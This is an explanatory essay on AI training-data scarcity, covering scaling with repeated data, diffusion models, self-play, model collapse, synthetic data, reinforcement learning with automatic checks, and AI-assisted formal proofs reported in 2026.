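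The 2024 date for high-quality English text was wrong, partly because the meaning of "high-quality" changed. Researchers had built a collection of 5 trillion tokens from carefully filtered web pages, and models trained on it did better than models trained on hand-picked sources such as books and encyclopedias. This made far more text worth using. The 2026 date is harder to judge because there is still no accepted measure of quality, as noted in the revision. The revision projects that the whole stock will be used sometime between this year and 2032.

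AI progress as a whole had not slowed by 2026, contrary to any prediction that a shortage of text would stop it by then. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's AI Index Report 2026, finds AI accelerating by nearly every conventional measure, though the same report records growing worry about peak data. Pretraining itself may still have slowed, since more of the recent gains have come from later stages of training and overall measures of progress combine the two.

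### What is a repeated token worth?

A developer who is short of text can train on the same text again. Most large language models up to 2023 were trained with only one pass over their data, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 passes.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) reports a set of training runs that kept the amount of computing fixed and replaced fresh text with repeats. A model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its error on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained on a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

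They summarised the results in a formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful in a single pass.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes.
- R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that R* is about 15. Each repeat is then worth about 6% less than the one before. For four passes, R is 3, and the formula gives

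D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−3/15)) = U + 15U × 0.181 ≈ 3.7U

For forty passes, R is 39:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−39/15)) = U + 15U × 0.926 ≈ 14.9U

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | 100% |
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U | 85% |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U | 38% |
| 40 | 40U | 14.9U | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 16U | Approaches zero |

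The first few repeats are almost as good as new text and take no more computing to process. Later repeats add less for the same computing. Forty passes take ten times as much computing as four but provide only four times as much effective data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that increase removes only about 40% of the error that comes from limited data.

If computing were unlimited, it would make sense to go much further. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as an efficient single-pass run would use. This cut the error by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computing. They also found that mixing Python code into a stock of English text, which takes less computing, could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

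### When repetition does harm

Under the effective-data formula, an extra pass is useless at worst, but in practice it can cause overfitting, in which the model memorises accidental details of its training text and then predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that the formula badly underestimated the error of runs that went wrong partway through, including models trained for 44 passes. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team left most such runs out of the fit. The figure of 14.9U for forty passes therefore describes training that goes well, and forty passes is close to the number at which some real runs failed.

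Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, deal with this by adding a penalty. They apply the Chinchilla formula as if every repeated token were new, then add a term for overfitting, which in its simplest form is

P·R·N/U

Here N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The damage rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. In hundreds of training runs of up to 16 passes, each further repeat did more damage than the last.

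The two formulas lead to opposite recommendations for using extra computing, so Lovelace and colleagues trained the models recommended under each. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. A perplexity of 17.7 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 17.7 equally likely tokens. Researchers are still adjusting the newer formula too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gets a better fit by letting one of its exponents vary.

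Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by comparing each training run that repeated data with runs on fresh text. In a second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. The average value of all the repeats fell to half that of new tokens after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, it would take about 25 passes to fall that far. Part of the difference probably arises because Chai and Xiong used none of the usual protections against overfitting.

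They also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. When every model had the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed near four at every size, so larger models can reuse text well if they start with more of it.

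The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Training on general web text for twelve passes still gave better results than one pass, but twelve passes over code from GitHub gave clearly worse results than one. Code is more repetitive, and a model overfits to it sooner. Showing a model the same batch many times in a row did far more harm than returning to it once per pass.

### Using more computing to save data

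Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if data were fixed and computing unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which is tiny by current standards. With the best choice of model size and number of passes over the data, the usual recipe reached an error of 3.75 nats per token. Larger models or more passes beyond that point increased the error.

Their first improvement was stronger regularisation, which means using methods that discourage overfitting. One such method is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. For the largest models, Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was about 30 times higher. With that change, larger models again did reliably better than smaller ones, and the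 trend implied an error of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. The models in such an ensemble tend to learn different patterns, so together they predict better than any one of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated 3.43 limit for a single model of any size.

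The estimated saving in data depends on how far one extrapolates. The usual recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the best single model that Kim and colleagues trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five such models. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 extrapolates to an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. The usual recipe already repeated its text, so all of these savings come on top of those from ordinary repetition.

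An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but distillation can replace it with a smaller model, called the student. The student trains on the original text and on text the ensemble generated. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one student with 300 million parameters, an eighth of their combined size. The student's error was 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the student's size trained in the normal way.

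A student model improved even when its only teacher was a single model of its own size. This is consistent with the rule that processing cannot add information, because the student also trained on the original text, and the teacher had not learned everything in that text. The result is a small demonstration that present models learn much less from their data than they could.

This method takes far more computing than ordinary training. Each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 140 times the size that the 20-to-1 rule recommends for 200 million tokens. If each made 16 passes over the text, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles implies, the group took about 140 × 16 × 5, or roughly 11,000, times as much computing as one pass with a model of the recommended size. A developer that now makes one such pass over all its text would need almost seven years to increase its computing power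 that much, at fourfold growth a year.

Kim and colleagues found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist with more. They also used the methods to train an existing 3-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly ahead of the 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion. The ensemble had an advantage in that comparison because the other model used the settings of an earlier study. Better settings and repeated passes over the data alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

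### The dispute over diffusion models

In 2025 two groups proposed training a different kind of model instead, called a masked diffusion model. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. In masked diffusion training, a random share of the tokens in a passage is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a fully hidden passage and fills it in over several steps. Different tokens are hidden on each training pass, so the same passage becomes a slightly different exercise.

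For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached an error of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to the diffusion models and got an R* of about 500. By that estimate, 100 passes over a text help a diffusion model about as much as one pass over 91 times as much fresh text.

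Diffusion models learn slowly at first, so they outperform autoregressive models only after a great deal of training. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the computing they need to match autoregressive models rises with the 2.17th power of the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much computing. For 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's dataset, their equation predicts a crossover near 10³¹ operations, about 400,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took. The equation was fitted to at most 100 million tokens, so it can't be trusted at that scale, but it gives leading developers little reason to switch.

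A second group reached the same conclusion by a different method. Ni (2025), a researcher at the National University of Singapore, announced the group's results that August in a post that also accused a concurrent study of methodological errors that could have led to flawed conclusions. The full paper, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion, which it describes as more than three times the "data potential". In the largest experiment, a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests. The group estimates that diffusion models need over 100 times as much computing as ordinary models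 to reach their best performance.

Ni and colleagues also question how other studies measure overfitting. After many passes over the same data, a model's error on new text can rise while its answers to test questions keep improving. The model becomes overconfident, which raises the error, but it still gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If so, studies that judge repetition by error alone may underestimate how many passes are useful.

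Critics argued that both groups had compared diffusion with badly tuned ordinary models. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained an ordinary model on the same randomly masked text used to train a diffusion model, and it did almost exactly as well. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and higher weight decay. Either change made the ordinary model outperform the diffusion model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran a fairer comparison by strengthening weight decay for both kinds of model.

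| Model and training method | Error after repeated training on 100 million tokens, Xu and colleagues (lower is better) | Average score on six tests after 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, Gao and colleagues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual weight decay | 3.88 | 46.8% |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.60 | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.42 | 50.0% |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.48 | Not tested |
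| Ordinary, dropout | Not tested | 51.3% |

Xu and colleagues call ordinary and diffusion models comparable. The last small gap in their results, an error of 3.42 for ordinary models and 3.48 for diffusion models, doesn't show that ordinary models are better, because the method of measuring a diffusion model's error can overstate it but not understate it.

Both groups defending diffusion had anticipated part of this criticism. They had tried masking and dropout on ordinary models and found that neither closed the gap. But they had left weight decay at its usual value of 0.1, and both critical studies found that raising it was enough. At small scale, the critics have the stronger case. Neither critical study repeated the test on 10 billion tokens of code, so that result has yet to be compared with a well-tuned ordinary model.

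Random masking is useful even without diffusion. Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary models that already had strong weight decay, and estimate that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

### What this means for the objection

With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a method that makes text go 3.75 times as far postpones the shortage by about a year and a half. Random masking would add less than four months. Ordinary repetition adds nothing to Epoch's date of 2028, because Epoch already assumes that developers repeat their text. As long as demand keeps growing exponentially, any one-off improvement delays the shortage by only a fixed amount of time. Supporters of the training-data version are therefore right that better use of existing text cannot sustain the past rate of scaling for long.

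A year and a half could still be more than enough time for a fast takeoff that began before usable text ran out. The text would run out sooner if AI systems quickly improved training methods, because more efficient training works like extra computing power.

A software intelligence explosion would run on fixed hardware, which rules out the methods that need the most computing power. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes computing power as "effectively unbounded" in the long run, since developers can add chips or train for longer. But over a few months with the same chips, a method that needs 100 or 10,000 times as much computing is of little use. Developers could still use methods that need little extra computing, such as stronger weight decay, which needs almost none. Lovelace and colleagues found that it reduced the damage from overfitting by about 70%, and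 developers had overlooked it for about five years. Defenders of fast takeoff can reasonably expect AI researchers to find more such improvements, especially since people found this one with small models that are quick to train.

None of these methods has been shown to work at the scale of leading models. The largest model in the repetition experiments had 8.7 billion parameters and made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, and its dataset is about 700 times larger. The ensembles trained from scratch used at most 1.6 billion tokens. Chai and Xiong found that models with more unique text per parameter tolerated more passes. This gives some reason for optimism, because leading models usually get more unique text per parameter than the large models in their tests did, but Chai and Xiong warn that their own models are far smaller than the leading ones.

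Of the shortages that Forethought distinguishes, repetition eases only the shortage of quantity, because more passes cannot supply skills that the text leaves out.

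## Can AI systems produce their own training data?

Developers also use AI systems to generate training examples. The idea is older than large language models, and its most famous success was in the board game Go.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with the rules of Go and an untrained neural network. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 lines of play, and this search usually found a better move than the network's initial choice. When a game ended, the rules determined who had won. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the winner and the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, so the next games were better training data.

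AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version played 29 million games over 40 days. Its Elo rating, calculated from game results, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its first choice. At that gap the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000, so the search was producing far better training examples than the network could produce alone. DeepMind also trained a network on games between human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the network trained through self-play was beating it within a day.

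AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and used the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, and it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. Self-play needed far more examples than a person does, but it could generate them quickly.

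### What did AlphaGo Zero show about takeoff?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge, spread across many companies, to keep any one project from racing ahead. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge humans had built up over centuries of Go and played better without it, and one laboratory had built it with a simple design. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without improving themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed. In a later discussion of takeoff with Ngo, he said that he "sure shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero".

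Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, but no small collection of them had come close to general intelligence. He argued that people should look at broadly capable systems to learn how complex such systems must be, and that one strong program built mainly around one tool is weak evidence about this.

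Yudkowsky had already conceded that Go is a closed system. He suggested that critics might now fall back on the claim that the wider world has "lots of empirical bits" that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. He called this a "new world-wrecking assumption", because the world would end if it were false. The assumption wasn't new, since Max More had made much the same argument in 1998 and Kevin Kelly in 2008.

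AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can reach a high level in a difficult field without human knowledge of that field beyond its rules. Because it was given the rules, it provides little evidence about fields where a system has to discover them. Language models did need human writing, as Hanson would have expected. DeepMind's lead was also short. In May 2018 Facebook released an open-source program, trained in much the same way, that had won all its games against top professionals.

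### Why generated data can teach something new

Go is one case of a more general method, which works when an answer is easier to check than to find:

1. A model proposes many solutions to a problem.
2. A program checks each one, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a number with a known answer.
3. The developer trains the model on the solutions that passed. In reinforcement learning, training also makes the failed ones less likely.
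4. The improved model tries again, usually on harder problems.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 200 attempts will include a correct solution about 87% of the time. This gives the developer a worked answer that the model would almost never have produced on its first try. After training on many such answers, the model may solve similar problems most of the time and occasionally solve harder problems that it had no realistic chance of solving before.

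In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed that a language model can improve by training on reasoning it wrote itself. Their model wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and they kept the reasoning that led to the right choice. When the model chose wrong, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. After several rounds of training on this reasoning, it scored 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% when they trained it on the answers alone, and a model 30 times larger, also trained on the answers alone, scored 73.0%.

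The method is consistent with the data-processing inequality. In Go and mathematics, the computer only works out what the rules already imply. In Zelikman's experiment, the answer key supplied some outside information. A pass-or-fail check can provide at most one bit of information per attempt, and much less when nearly every attempt fails.

The method breaks down in two situations. If p is effectively zero, the model never produces anything worth keeping, so a developer has to find easier problems that lead up to the hard one. The other danger is a checker that makes mistakes. If it passes every correct answer, but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of correct answers among those that pass is

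p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, 96% of the answers it accepts are correct when the model is right 20% of the time. That share falls to about half when the model is right 1% of the time, and to 9% when it is right 0.1% of the time. A small flaw in the checker therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, where new training data would be most valuable.

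### Model collapse

In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models can get worse when trained on generated text that nobody has checked. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The models became worse at predicting real articles, with perplexity rising from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

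They called this model collapse. It happens partly because rare things disappear. If a fact appears once in every thousand passages and a model writes a thousand passages, there is a 37% chance that none will mention it, in which case the next model can't learn it. Errors also build up, because each model learns from its predecessor's mistakes as if they were genuine examples.

Many readers took the result as a warning that AI-written text on the web would ruin future models, but the experiment threw away the real articles after the first generation. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of them, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues then compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model where each generation fits a line to data, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n.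 If the developer keeps everything, the error is at most

first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is ten times its starting level if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, but at most 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times its starting level, however many generations follow. The same contrast appeared in small language models and in models that generate images and molecules.

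This removes the strongest reason for expecting inevitable collapse, since developers can keep the old web data. It doesn't show that unchecked synthetic text is useful. Later in 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues calculated that in some simple models, making even 1% of a dataset synthetic could stop larger datasets from reducing the error. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that on two tasks where training on generated data caused collapse, selecting the better examples prevented it, even when the checker was imperfect.

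### Rephrased and synthetic text

Most pretraining text has no answer that a program can check. Developers can still use a model to rewrite existing pages, for example as encyclopedia entries or as questions and answers. Rewriting adds no facts, but it gives the model being trained several wordings of the same fact, so it can't rely on memorising one sentence.

Moonshot tested rewritten training text for Kimi K2 in 2025. A model trained on ten passes over the original Wikipedia text scored 23.8% on a test of factual questions. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. The facts and the total number of passes were the same, so the gain of about five points came from the rewording.

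Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models and found that training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. In the larger experiments, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error with a fifth to a tenth as much training. If that reduction held for leading models, and demand for text kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would delay a shortage by roughly two years. But the experiments were much smaller than the training of leading models, and some of the reduction may overlap with what developers already gain from repeating text.

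Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, shows the strengths and weaknesses of synthetic text. About 40% of its pretraining tokens were synthetic, and its main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 56.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against GPT-4o's 50.6%, and also did better in competition mathematics. On short questions about obscure facts, it scored 3.0%, against GPT-4o's 39.4%. Small models retain few facts however they are trained, so the synthetic data can't explain the whole gap. Still, the results fit the theory. Practice on generated problems can improve reasoning beyond the teacher's level, but generated text can't supply facts that are missing from both the teacher and its sources.

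### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration of reinforcement learning as a source of data in January 2025. To make R1-Zero, the company trained its pretrained V3 model on mathematics and programming problems, without any examples of how to reason. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using a required layout. On the AIME, a difficult competition for American school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model began to write longer solutions and to go back over its steps.

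DeepSeek still needed a supply of problems with known answers. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that need by having a model set its own tasks. It wrote short programs and tried to predict their output, work out an input from the output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A Python interpreter supplied the correct results. Training rewarded the model more for setting tasks it could solve some of the time than for setting tasks it always or never solved. Its average score on separate tests of programming and mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. This is close to self-play, but the model had already learned programming from a lot of human-written code.

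Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether such gains reflect new ability by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. On one set of science and mathematics questions, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. Training had apparently made the models more reliable at what they could already do, while narrowing the range of methods they tried.

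Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding one mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Most of that model's improvement therefore can't have come from information in the rewards. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

These results were a good reason to doubt some claims made in 2025, but they don't show a general limit. Researchers at NVIDIA continued reinforcement learning for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and their model solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. AlphaGo Zero also improved through thousands of small steps, and it eventually played in ways that its starting network would never have produced by chance.

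Faulty checks are a more lasting problem. *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The fierce AI data companies"; Huang Xiaoyi and Wang Zhaoyang, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks scored by automatic tests, after an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks. People had already reviewed every task in the set once. For the audit, OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate across the whole set was probably lower.

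### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics suits the method better than any other large field. A proof needs no measurements of the world, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every step explicit. People have written and reviewed a shared library of Lean definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. DeepMind started from about a million problems written by people, used a language model to turn them into many millions of formal statements, and trained AlphaProof to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations and practised on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Their combined score would have earned a silver medal.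 AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn from its own verified work, because DeepMind described how it was trained.

By 2026 the results had gone far beyond school competitions. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Anthropic solved this with a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones.

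*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours with no internet access and no researcher directing them. But the agents started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the standard route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run.

In October the company Axiom Math released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that the original proof took about 100 mathematicians and more than 500 articles. The company's plan for its agents drew on 139 source works, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The result was largely a translation of existing knowledge,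 but checking a translation can also correct its source. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was in the argument for one component, which Axiom Math repaired by an alternative route.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was new mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The function's zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

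In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, repeating a standard construction about √X times when dealing with primes up to size X. Alpöge's timeline of the advances begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so one company's AI seems to have built on mathematics generated by another's within weeks.

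*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The longest uses these repeated constructions to set an upper limit on certain sums over primes. The next shows that a zero on one side of the line would eventually make the sums exceed that limit. The last uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the other side.

The check was far stricter than a set of software tests. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

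| Project | Published in 2026 | Time taken | Lean code | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | September | 11 days | 13 million lines | The known proof, Mathlib and a researcher's direction |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | About 15,000 published pages, a plan and staff direction |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | November | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million lines | The known route, 60 statements and 47 lemmas from the first run |
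| Riemann hypothesis | November | Months | 17 million lines | An expert's central ideas and guidance, plus existing number theory |

Few people expected this. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) cites a panel of experienced forecasters who gave a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

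The projects show that a trained model can do a great deal in mathematics with almost no new outside data, but also how much human work it had to draw on. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the result seems to have needed its guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. It also quotes Tim Gowers, who wrote that the OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős conjecture in May "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

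Critics can fairly say that no system has done any of this without first reading mathematics. But mathematicians had access to the human literature too, and they did not learn from it how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The missing step followed from what people already knew, and defenders of fast takeoff had expected a better thinker to make discoveries of this kind.

The proofs could also be used as training data. Williams thinks the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. But line counts exaggerate the proofs' value, since the second Fermat proof was a seventh as long as the first. Landymore (2026) notes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge suspects most of his proof is unnecessary. Even so, developers can now get more verified mathematics by paying for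 computing instead of waiting for people to write it.

### Where the checks come from people

In most other kinds of work, somebody has to build a way to check the results. An RL environment for office work might need a copy of the software, realistic files, tasks of the right difficulty and a way to tell whether the result is good. For medical or legal answers, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a model applies when it grades another model's answer. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations about health.

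Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that a lack of human expertise severely limits this work. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Writing the tasks requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He thinks this might change, but warns that anyone who goes too quickly now will "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial reason to stress how hard environments are to make, since his company sells them, but he also sees the shortage first-hand.

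Spending has risen quickly. Transformer puts AI companies' purchases of outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing. It also cites guesses that about 20% of computing goes into generating data, which would mean the companies spend billions producing their own data as well. One supplier, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to a financial document described by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"). About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. If each of them earned $400 an hour, the rate for lawyers in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), their share would have bought about a million hours of work, or a thousand people working full time for six months. Most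 earn less, so the actual total is higher.

Demand also comes from Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, though this covers far more than RL environments. Huang and Wang report that prices within China are 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work.

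Although these prices seem to fit the training-data version of the objection, under which useful examples would become more expensive, they don't test it fairly because the product has changed. Developers used to buy labels for single pictures and sentences, whereas these prices are for recordings of someone finishing a whole task. A fair test would track the price of the same kind of example over several years.

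A large budget doesn't guarantee good data either. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data") describes a Chinese data order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only 5% of the items were careful work, and the rest were padding. Buyers have started testing each supplier's data by training models with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Huxiu also reports that the American supplier Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time.

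AI systems already help write tasks and rubrics, so each expert can produce more of them. The expert's judgement is harder to replace, because a rubric written by the model being trained would tend to omit whatever the model misses. The proof checker Lean catches such mistakes in mathematics, but no similar program exists for legal advice.

### Have the gains been greatest where AI can practise?

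Szabo's expectation that progress would be much faster in fields with good simulators has held up well for reinforcement learning. Go, chess, programming and mathematics all fit, though mathematics requires a small correction, because Lean checks proofs without simulating anything. The training needs an easy and reliable way to check results, and a simulator is one way to provide it.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, allows a more direct comparison because it was the company's first public model to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Human judges strongly preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in personal writing. The comparison covers only two models, and writing quality is harder to measure than mathematical correctness, but the difference was in the direction Szabo would have expected.

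His expectation fits the years from 2019 to 2023 much less well. The largest gains then were in translation, summarising, conversation and general knowledge, none of which had a simulator. The web already had enough good examples for models to learn these by imitation. A field can therefore progress quickly if it has either plenty of good examples or an easy way to check answers, and the slow fields should be those with neither.

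Opinions differ on how far the recent gains will spread. Williams suggests that they may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which in his view includes improving AI itself.

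## Do AI systems need far more data than people, and does it matter?

AI companies buy so many expert examples because present systems learn little from each one. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote about this weakness in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He isn't sure that they have become much better at learning from a given amount of data.

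### 200 million tokens against trillions

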